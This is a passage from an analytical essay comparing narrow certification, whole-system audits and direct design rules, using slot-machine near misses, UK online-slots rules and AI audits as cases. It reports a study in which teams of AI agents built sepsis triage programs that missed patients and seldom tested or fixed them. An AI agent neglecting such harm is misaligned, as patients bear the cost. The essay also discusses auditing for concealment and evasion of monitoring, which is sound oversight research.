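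Industry can still influence the process earlier, when officials decide which tests to require, as manufacturers did at Nevada's hearings. But changing a written rule at least leaves a record. Anyone can read in GLI's revision notes that it removed the near-miss limit, along with its stated reason. A laboratory's private decision to be lenient with a client would leave much less evidence.

### A rigged deck

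Narrow tests catch serious cheating. In 1989, the same year they allowed clustering to continue, Nevada's regulators found that American Coin, a Las Vegas company, had rigged video poker machines to withhold the royal flush, the hand that pays the jackpot.

A rule that video poker must follow the odds of a real deck makes it simple to judge a machine programmed to block a winning card. A player who uses good strategy gets a royal flush about once in 40,000 hands. The probability of getting none in N hands on a fair machine is (1 − 1/40,000)ᴺ, which falls to 1% at about 184,000 hands. A person playing 600 hands an hour would need roughly 300 hours to play that many. A laboratory can instead simulate the hands by computer, or read the program and find the instruction that blocks the card.

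The payback percentage alone might not reveal the fraud. In a common version of the game, royal flushes account for only about 2 percentage points of the payback, so a machine that never dealt one could still return far more than the 75% minimum. The test works because the rule is specific enough that nobody has to decide whether the machine is manipulative. But the test's success in catching hidden cheating doesn't justify ignoring a practice that regulators already know about.

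### What a proof about 123 libraries covers

An ambitious recent example of narrow verification comes from software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

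The work began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can show that a bug exists, but it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. Suppose a program reads one item from a list of ten, and the user supplies the item's number. A fuzz test might try 3, 7 and 12. A proof would show that the program always checks that the number is between 1 and 10 before reading, so no number can make it read outside the list.

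Anthropic and Theorem restated the pass condition of each fuzz test as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of that property, and Rocq checked it. Each proof guarantees that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code by a programmer). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

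The attempts to prove the code safe also exposed defects. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a security flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

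Each condition in the guarantee also marks a limit.

| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, the small test programs that call the libraries | Library code that none of these programs reaches |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs that run a single thread | Errors that arise when several threads run at once |
| Code compiled for RISC-V chips, within a model of Linux | Versions compiled for other chips, and any mistake in the model |
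| Normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Wrong or harmful results that cause none of these |

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 chips are much more common in real deployments than RISC-V chips, though harder to model. Someone who runs an x86 version of one of the libraries is running different compiled code from the code in the proof. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof doesn't cover unpatched copies.

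The last row of the table matters most for audits. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break the implicit rules for how software should behave. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that accepts the same discount code twice may never crash. A program can also harm people while doing exactly what its maker intends. A manufacturer could build a heavily clustered slot machine entirely from proven libraries without making any of the proofs false.

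Tolmach and Klaus write that "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result". A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but it cannot establish whether the model matches the real program or whether the specification expresses what people want.

### Who makes a thing verifiable

Critics of narrow certification argue that what counts as "verifiable" depends as much on where somebody drew the boundary as on what anyone can measure. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, quote the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". A property may look impossible to audit only because people have not yet agreed on a measure, kept the necessary records or given auditors access to them.

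Formal verification shows how quickly the boundary of what can be verified can move. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. One is forward secrecy, which protects past messages if an attacker later steals a user's keys, and is a much richer property than not crashing. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, resting on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip's behavior that people have to trust. This became possible because proofs took less effort to produce and a team did the work of stating what the code should guarantee, not because Signal's code became easier to understand.

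A rule that auditors may certify only what they can verify today creates a bad incentive, because a company benefits if nobody defines a measure for its most profitable harm. Gaming regulators had such a measure but did not use it.

A defender of narrow certification should accept this last criticism. The arguments from repeatability and legal certainty both support a numerical limit on near misses over a vague ban. Applied consistently, the position would have required Nevada to test more than it did. It is less useful where no agreed measure exists, as with the effect of a companion chatbot on a lonely user over several months. In such cases, an auditor who follows it can only decline to make a claim.

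### An honest statement of scope

A narrow certificate need not mislead anyone if it states clearly what it leaves out. This is the best reply available to supporters of narrow certification, and some developers of verified software already try to work this way. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) explains how Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, presents its guarantees. Cryspen aims to state which modules it has verified, which properties it has proved, and which compilers and other tools users must take on trust. It also reruns the proofs whenever someone changes the code.

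In Bhargavan's experience, the bugs found in the cryptographic library HACL* over nine years of use were mostly in unverified code around the verified core. Twice, however, the developers found mistakes in the specifications, which meant they had been proving the code correct against a wrong description.

A short claim can easily suggest more than its proof covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a compression program that its supporters had presented as verified from end to end. More than 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the program's own code. The proofs, written in Lean, had assumed that the software that runs Lean programs was sound, but the runs found a memory error there. They also found that a 156-byte file could crash the program's archive reader, which the proofs had never covered. "Verified" was accurate for the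 compression code, but opening that file would still have crashed the program.

In an honest certificate for Wilson's slot machine, the laboratory might state that the random numbers passed its tests, that the payback is at least 85.6%, and that it did not assess how often jackpot symbols appear beside the payline. If buyers and players read and understood this statement, the manufacturer could no longer imply that the laboratory had approved the near misses.

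But the statement would correct only the impression the certificate gives, and the reels would still mislead the player. A laboratory also cannot list everything it leaves untested, so somebody has to decide which omissions to mention. The laboratory or its regulator must already have judged that near misses could harm the player if it names them and leaves out the color of the cabinet.

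## The case for auditing the whole system and the company behind it

Advocates of wide audits want the auditor to examine the finished product as people use it, along with the company that decides how it works, because a wider audit leaves fewer omissions to explain. At a slot-machine manufacturer, that would mean asking the designers why so many blank stops sit beside the 7s.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement of this position for AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits of leading AI companies (Fortune, 2026). The paper's proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Auditors would use non-public information to check whether a company's safety and security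 claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards.

### Why look at the company

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a system but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might examine a company's best-known chatbot while a riskier version runs inside the company or for a single customer. The company might later change the filters, tools or hidden instructions around a model, so the system in use is no longer the one tested. It might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, exposed to theft. Or it might build a dangerous product from parts that each passed their tests.

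Gaming regulators detect later changes by taking a hash of each program file. A hash of an AI model's weights would not be enough, because a company can change a chatbot's behavior by rewriting its hidden instructions without altering the weights.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters because computing power the company cannot account for may have gone into a model the auditors have never seen. Governance covers who approves a release, how the company handles incidents and whether staff feel free to raise problems. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discussed shifting attention from individual models to the organizations that build them, in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode. For a misleading product, governance records may be the best evidence. If managers met and chose to maximize the hours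 people spend with a chatbot, auditors could learn more from the minutes of that meeting than from any test of the chatbot.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Many safety properties do not compose, meaning that a system can lack them even when every part has them. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm when other software lets it carry out a long series of actions with tools. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even if the model has worrying abilities. Testing only the model can therefore pass a dangerous product or fail a safe one.

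Wilson's slot machine is a small example: each part passes its test, but the window as a whole misleads the player.

#### A team that lets patients die

Two recent experiments measured how AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, perform in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running the same model. One agent managed the team and divided the job into eight pieces. The other eight each programmed one piece and could not message one another. The researchers tested five Claude models, which Anthropic had trained to behave well as individual agents.

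In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could catch 95% of sepsis cases on a budget of $1,000 per patient. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. That would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. Within the budget, the program could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases. The share of cases caught therefore shows how the builders weighed lives against money.

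With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points less of the cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. In another task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the safety score was the share of its top 50 that was not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behavior from tests of the single agent, or even from the same team's results on a different task.

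The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own assignments and were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for those three behaviors, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. An AI model classified the behaviors from transcripts, so some labels may be wrong, and the explanation held up much less well in the news task.

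The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the finished system's safety, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams organized this way scored 32 points higher than ordinary teams. Having a reviewer approve each piece did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. For audits, this suggests that approving every part is a poor substitute for having somebody test the assembled product and act on the result.

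#### A message that arrives too late

In the other experiment, each agent worked for a different person. For *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several people share something limited, such as a budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared a coordinator agent that serves everybody with a team in which each person has an agent and the agents can message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

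| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget for AI computing | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with a patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, with all details in one call | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 83% | 71% |

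In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings in which one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the team. In 94% to 99% of completed team orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but it had the request in view at checkout in only 47% to 67% of them.

A small change to the ordering platform, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages, helped Opus 5 succeed in 73% of the cases it had previously failed. When the researchers reran those cases without the change, it succeeded in 46%. The fix didn't alter the model, so an auditor who tested only the model would have missed the problem.

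The experiments do not show how often safe parts make an unsafe product. Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier research had already found a gap. In the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, the coordinator had an advantage because it received everyone's requests directly, and many of the failures, such as a wrong food order, were disappointing but not dangerous. Teams are also not always worse than their coordinators. With better instructions, the Opus 5 clinic team succeeded 95% of the time and its coordinator 84%. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a product must be safe if its parts are, and these experiments provide several.

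### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can check everything a large company does, so Brundage and colleagues rank audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditors verify for themselves.

At **AAL-1** (limited assurance), auditors examine one system. They test several versions by sending requests and reading the answers, and they can switch some safety filters on and off. They also see a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff, but they mostly rely on the company's statements for the rest. They might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

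At AAL-2, which gives moderate assurance, auditors also get partial access to the model's internal workings, review records of release decisions and past incidents, and interview staff in several departments. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. An audit at this level can expose careless work or a company that ignores its own rules, if the sampled areas are typical and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditors.

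**AAL-3**, high assurance, gives auditors full access to every model and the authority to examine any process or decision. Auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them, and a certificate lapses when something important changes. These audits should catch most attempts at concealment, but someone who believed the company would cheat at every opportunity still could not rely on them when the stakes were very high.

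**AAL-4**, very high assurance, is meant for that skeptic. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident records and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

| Level | Time | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
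| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems, or practices that differ from the documents |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

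Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. An AAL-1 audit covers one system and provides little information about the rest of the company.

Keeping an audit current is also difficult. Krywko observed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and monitor the system's behavior automatically in between.

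#### What it costs

Testing a whole system takes a lot of computing as well as staff time. Paliskara and colleagues processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to run 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents. An auditor testing many versions of a product would have to pay for that computing for each one.

Supporters reply that customers, insurers and investors can rely on the same audit instead of each making their own inquiries, and that regulators can reserve the expensive levels for the greatest risks. This is persuasive for the largest developers, but less so for a small company that sells a companion chatbot built on somebody else's model. Brundage and colleagues leave such companies out of their proposal unless the companies significantly extend the model's abilities, and say that separate checks should cover particular uses. A company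 that adds a harmful design to an audited model could therefore escape the audit.

#### Access to secrets

The information that would reassure outsiders is often what a company most needs to protect. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and even an honest auditor might leak the weights by accident.

An auditor can work on the company's premises, or a team can divide the material so that few people see all of it. Software can also let auditors test a model without copying it, while hiding the tests from the company. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Gaming machine manufacturers have handed over source code and working machines for decades and stayed in business, which is some reassurance. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion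 if a company refuses access without a good reason.

An auditor who wants to know what a product is for may not need the most dangerous secrets. A company can state in a sentence what its chatbot maximizes, and nobody could copy the model from that sentence.

### Is harmful design in scope?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behavior, information security failures, and "emergent social phenomena". The last includes addiction to AI, emotional dependence on it, psychosis it brings on, and self-harm it facilitates. So if a company designed a chatbot to be hard to leave and its users became dependent, the audit would cover that harm.

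This covers more than some laws do. According to the paper's comparison, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave this category out, while the European Union's code of practice and the companies' policies include part of it.

The proposal focuses on harm that auditors can link directly to what a company did or failed to do. It leaves out structural risks, such as people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI, or society becoming more vulnerable to power cuts, though Brundage and colleagues do not oppose auditing those risks. They tested their categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that the categories left out only incidents that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm.

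However, listing dependence as a risk does not tell an auditor which designs to reject. The auditor would compare the company with its own policies, applicable regulations and good industry practice. If none of these limits how far a chatbot may be designed to keep people talking, the auditor has little to compare the design with. Brundage and colleagues would let experts write extra criteria in such cases, but acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists. Their sample conclusions for the four levels concern cyberattacks, release procedures, undisclosed training and restrictions on further training, not dependence.

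A higher assurance level would not solve this, because the levels mainly reflect how hard it would be for a company to hide something. Nevada's regulators knew about clustering and allowed it, so an AAL-4 audit could have confirmed every number on every par sheet and still passed the machines.

### An early trial

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried out a broad review. They call it "assurance" rather than an audit because it examines how people built a system as well as how it performs, and aims to help them improve it. They require a review to cover both process and outcomes, include every stage of the work and everyone affected, give clear instructions, recommend specific improvements, and have evidence that it is usable and effective.

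Their prototype has a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a report template and a grid of good practices. Reviewers use the grid to grade each aspect of a system from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

The researchers applied the method to a private firm's tool for labeling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people at the firm and seven involved with the housing tool, then asked six outside experts about the method. The researchers learned that the firm's managers had pushed the project to show that they were doing something with AI. One participant described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed it. A test of how accurately the tool labeled documents could not have revealed these problems. At the agency, one intended user of the housing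 tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

But the trial examined only process, though the method promises to examine outcomes too. The researchers collected no data on how either system performed, and they interviewed nobody from the communities that the tools affected. One expert could not imagine any organization they had worked with agreeing to an outside review, which suggests that few companies would volunteer.

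### Conclusions that nobody can disprove

Another expert repeatedly called the method too high-level. This is a serious problem for wide audits in general. A second laboratory can repeat a chi-square test, but if an auditor reports that a company's governance is sound, it is hard to say what evidence would count against that. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor might agree that the risk from a company's models "is currently low", which would be similarly hard to disprove.

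Researchers who study AI in its social setting face the same difficulty. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic studies and called those that look beyond the software to the communities and institutions around it "ecosystem audits". In one, researchers held workshops with social workers and with families affected by child-welfare algorithms. Birhane and colleagues found that such studies more often demand comprehensive changes to policy, but their methods are more diffuse and less precise than those of narrower audits.

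Auditors do best to break a general conclusion into claims that somebody could disprove. For example, one auditor can report that managers followed the release procedure for a particular product, and another can check the records. The sepsis experiment shows that a claim about a whole system can be as exact as one about a part, since anyone with the same program and patients can count the missed cases. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to write down their questions and criteria before they see the results, so that it is harder to adjust a conclusion afterward. Some findings from interviews will remain matters of judgment, and the audit report should label them as such.

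### A well-managed company with a harmful product

Even if every claim is precise, the auditor may not ask about the product's purpose. A company may keep careful records, train its staff and follow its release procedure while it builds something that harms its users. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk or protect AI companies more than people.

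The grid that Kim and colleagues developed illustrates the danger, because one row gives the top grade to a system that "aligns with existing best practices and fits into the business model". A chatbot that keeps people talking for hours fits the business model of a company that earns more the longer they stay. In 1989 a heavily clustered slot machine would have done well on that row too, because nearly every machine in Nevada had near misses of some kind. But reviewers must also ask what problem the system solves and whether using AI brings a net benefit, and to take the second question seriously they must ask who benefits.

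Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that such questions should be compulsory. They cite a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs rather than how ill the patient was. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Replacing cost with a better measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only whether the program predicted costs accurately could have approved it.

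Under Ragnedda and Ruiu's "power test", an auditor would ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains, who is harmed by errors, and who can challenge a decision. The company would have to name any stand-in measure it used, such as cost in place of medical need, and explain why it chose that one. The maker of a companion chatbot would have to explain what hours of conversation are supposed to represent. But Ragnedda and Ruiu consider the test most justified in areas such as health, work, credit and policing. They don't list entertainment or companionship, so a regulator who followed their list closely might never apply the test to such a chatbot.

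Supporters of narrow certification will object that auditors should not make policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree, but reply that whoever chose the objective has already made a policy choice. The auditor would report that choice and who made it, and leave lawmakers, courts and the people affected to decide what to do.

That reply is sound, but it depends on somebody acting on the audit's report. Nevada's regulators heard about the extra jackpot symbols from the manufacturers. A wide audit would have put the same facts in writing, but the regulators could still have approved the machines.

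## The case for ruling on the design directly

Regulators can read an accurate account of a harmful design and approve it anyway, as Nevada's did with clustering. Some designs may therefore call for a rule rather than a better audit. Lawmakers, or a regulator answerable to them, would decide which features a product may have, and the auditor would only check whether the product complies.

Ruling on the design directly would not require auditors to do anything that a supporter of narrow certification would object to. The extra work would fall to lawmakers, who would have to describe the unacceptable feature precisely enough for someone to test for it. For example, a laboratory can check a minimum time between spins more easily than it can check a random number generator.

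A rule also helps companies that dislike a feature but would copy it to keep up with rivals, as Bally and IGT said they would in 1983. If the law bans the feature for everyone, no company is at a disadvantage for leaving it out. The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* supported limiting bets by regulation partly because the limit would apply to every operator and Parliament could scrutinize it.

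### Britain's rules for online slots

The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, restricted the design of online slots in October 2021. It started with slots because it associated them with intense play and high risk. Slots players lost £67 a month on average, compared with £45 for people who placed bets and £36 for players of other casino products, according to Chambers and Partners' *Gambling Commission announces measures to make online casino games safer by design*.

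The first four rows of the table cover features that the Gambling Commission banned outright, as listed by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). The Commission later extended similar rules to other online games, as described in its *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* (RTS refers to its remote gambling and software technical standards).

| Feature | Online slots, from October 2021 | Other online casino games, from January 2025 |
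|---|---|---|
| Time from the start of one game to the next | At least 2.5 seconds | At least 5 seconds, except in poker between players |
| Autoplay | Banned | Banned |
| Celebrating a return no larger than the stake | Banned | Banned |
| Features that speed up the result or suggest the player controls it | Banned | Banned |
| Playing several games at once | Banned for slots | Operators may not offer tools for it |

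A tester needs only a clock to check the spin rule. The product fails if one slot game can start 2.3 seconds after the last.

The rule on celebrations deals with losses disguised as wins. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 14 responsible product design* defines celebrating as using sounds or visual effects associated with a win. After such a loss, the game may show the amount returned, briefly mark the winning line and play a short sound, but not its winning tune, so a tester has to judge whether a short sound counts as a tune.

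The Commission also had to decide what counted as autoplay. Poker software may still post players' compulsory opening bets automatically, and bingo software may still mark off their numbers. The law firm Wiggin explains that the Commission excluded bingo marking because the ban concerns starting a new game, not what happens during one.

### What changed after 2021

In June 2023 the Gambling Commission published an evaluation of its own rules, *Assessment of online games design changes*. It covered more than 18 months and relied on a quarterly telephone survey, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK Gambling Commission says slot reforms helped reduce play intensity*. The Commission also compared data from a sample of gambling businesses before and after the change.

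Players did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower games. Sessions became shorter, and long sessions became less common. Fewer people reported playing several slots at once, a statistically significant drop. The Commission found no sizeable shift to other gambling products and no evidence that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less.

Slots remained popular, however. The Gambling Commission found that players at the sampled businesses made 36.5 billion spins in the six months after the change, about 2.5% more than the 35.6 billion in the six months before. Players' ability to stop when they intended to did not change significantly.

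It is hard to tell how much of the improvement the rules caused. They applied to all licensed online slots at once, so no British players were left on the old games for comparison. As the Gambling Commission acknowledged, many people were already playing more slowly than one spin every 2.5 seconds, so the time limit made no difference to them.

The evaluation could not establish whether fewer people developed a gambling problem, because the Health Survey for England had changed its method between 2018 and 2021 and a new national gambling survey had no results yet. The evidence suggests that a regulator can make play less intense by changing a few features, but it doesn't show how much harm this prevents.

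### Limits on the stake

A minimum spin time limits how often people can bet but not how much. In 2025 the government also capped online slot stakes at £5 a spin for all adults from April 9, and at £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from May 21 (Gambling Commission, 2026). Ministers had consulted on options from £2 to £15, according to the *Government response to consultation on proposals* from DCMS, the department responsible for gambling.

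Together the two limits cap what a player can wager in an hour on one game. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can make at most 1,440 spins an hour, staking up to £7,200 at £5 a spin or £2,880 at £2. The expected loss is the amount staked multiplied by the share the game keeps. On a game with a payback of 95%, the maximum expected loss is £360 an hour for an older adult and £144 for a younger one.

Under the government's impact assessment, the measure would succeed if the average loss per session fell among people at risk of harm. The table shows two quarters under the limits, with changes from the same quarter a year earlier. Gross gambling yield is the money operators keep after paying out winnings, so it equals what players lose. The figures come from SBC News (2026) and AlienWP's *UK online gambling yield rises 7% to £1.55 billion in Q1 2026*.

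| Online slots | October to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross gambling yield | £788 million (up 10%) | £773 million (up 12%) |
| Spins | 25.7 billion (up 7%) | 25.1 billion (up 7%) |
| Active accounts | 4.6 million a month (up 5%) | 4.8 million (up 6%) |
| Sessions longer than an hour | Down 16% | Down 12% |

In the second of these quarters, the average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, or about 5%. But yield grew faster than the number of accounts, so the average account lost about 6% more over the quarter than a year earlier. This happened because players played more often. The figures imply about 202 million sessions, up from about 172 million.

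Even the fall in losses per session may partly reflect a change in measurement. Some operators had changed how they measure session length, according to SoloAzar's *UK gambling market shows mixed performance in Q3*. An operator that starts counting a new session after a shorter pause will report more sessions, with a smaller average loss in each, from the same play. The loss per account doesn't depend on how operators count sessions.

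This doesn't prove that the limits failed, because losses might have risen further without them, and the published averages cover everyone, not only people at risk. The Gambling Commission expected early findings from an official evaluation by the end of 2026. Its *Market overview* (2026) was the last release in this data series, so outsiders will find it harder to follow the trend themselves.

### Looser rules in the United States

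Nevada allows autoplay, but the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require the player to physically confirm that they want it and do not allow it to start when a button is held down. Nevada also requires a "reasonable" pause between games. Two laboratories could disagree about what is reasonable, whereas every tester would reach the same result using Britain's 5-second requirement.

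The rule took effect on March 13, 2026, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026). A note in the draft shows it was previously a laboratory policy. Putting it in the standard at least lets manufacturers and the public see it and argue about it.

In July 2026 Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) issued a draft of version 4.0 of GLI-19, its standard for online gambling. Under the draft, *Standards for Interactive Gaming Systems* (2026), players could limit their deposits and wagers, take a time-out of up to 72 hours or suspend their accounts for longer. They generally could not loosen a limit until its period ended. These requirements would apply only if the account software supports such tools. Autoplay would stay off until the player turned it on, and each regulator could prohibit it.

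Other clauses restrict how a game influences the player. It must not encourage people to chase losses, bet more or continue after they have indicated that they want to stop. It must not show near misses for a top award more often than "would naturally occur under the game's mathematics or rules".

That wording may not catch clustering. On a clustered reel, the designer's list of virtual stops is part of the game's mathematics. A laboratory that used this list as its baseline would find the expected number of near misses and pass the game, while one that took "naturally" to mean an evenly weighted reel would fail it. GLI could settle this by specifying which baseline laboratories should use.

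GLI (2026) says in its summary of the changes that the draft adds or expands controls on the "use of algorithmic processing technologies". No section of the draft has that name. The closest provisions require operators to tell players when they are talking to a chatbot, offer them a human contact and have people review the chatbot's conversations periodically. Operators must also have ways to detect players at risk, and may use analytical software to do so. They may not let software alone make decisions that significantly affect a player where a regulator forbids this. These provisions do not address what operators optimize the software for, such as time spent playing.

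GLI also separates technical requirements, which a laboratory can certify, from internal controls, which an auditor reviews if the regulator asks. The near-miss clause is a technical requirement, while the rules on chatbots and on detecting players at risk are internal controls. A certified game could therefore run on a site whose operator has never had those controls audited.

### Rules for companion chatbots

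California has begun to regulate specific features of AI products in a similar way. The governor approved its companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on October 13, 2025. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive state law on these products. Most of the law's duties took effect on January 1, 2026, and annual reporting begins on July 1, 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

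California's SB-243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. Operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* notes that the law adds protections for minors and lets people sue over violations. Operators must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

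A tester can check the three-hour reminder with a clock, just as they can check a gaming machine's spin time. Other duties are harder to test. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal thoughts, and experts could disagree about which methods qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says that operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to comply, which could conflict with their privacy obligations.

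The law does not limit how far a company may go in designing a chatbot to keep adults talking. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Ruling on the design directly works only if lawmakers are willing to do it, and they hear from the industry just as Nevada's regulators did.

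### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union has chosen a broad prohibition. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related clause protects people from systems that exploit them because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

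The ban could cover a companion chatbot that uses guilt to pressure a lonely user into paying for a subscription they can't afford. Because the effect is enough, a regulator would not have to prove that the developers planned it, which matters when the behavior emerges from training. But each condition requires judgment, so an auditor could not certify compliance the way a laboratory certifies a spin time. The Australian and New Zealand rule against "improperly" indicating a near miss has the same weakness.

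### When designers replace a banned feature

A designer barred from using one feature can look for another with the same effect. The Gambling Commission anticipated some of these substitutions. Players who could no longer speed up one slot might have played two side by side, so the Commission banned that too. The law firm Harris Hagan quotes another clause that prohibits combining several slots titles in a way that makes simultaneous play easier. The Commission's definition of slots also includes games with unconventional reels, so a developer can't avoid the rules just by changing the shape of the reel.

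The 2023 evaluation reported that the Commission had neither detected nor heard of any new game that breached the rules. This is reassuring evidence that developers are not evading the rules, but it does not rule out lawful replacements for banned features. For instance, the limits on spin time and stakes do not restrict the payback percentage. If a developer lowered it from 95% to 90%, the expected loss at the maximum stake would double from £360 to £720 an hour.

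The figures for 2025 and 2026 do not rule this out. Yield per spin rose by about 3% in the first of the two quarters and 5% in the second, although the most expensive spins had become illegal. Players may have bet more per spin within the limit, games may have paid back less, or inflation may explain part of the rise. A regulator could check whether games paid back less by comparing the payback percentages of popular games before and after the limit.

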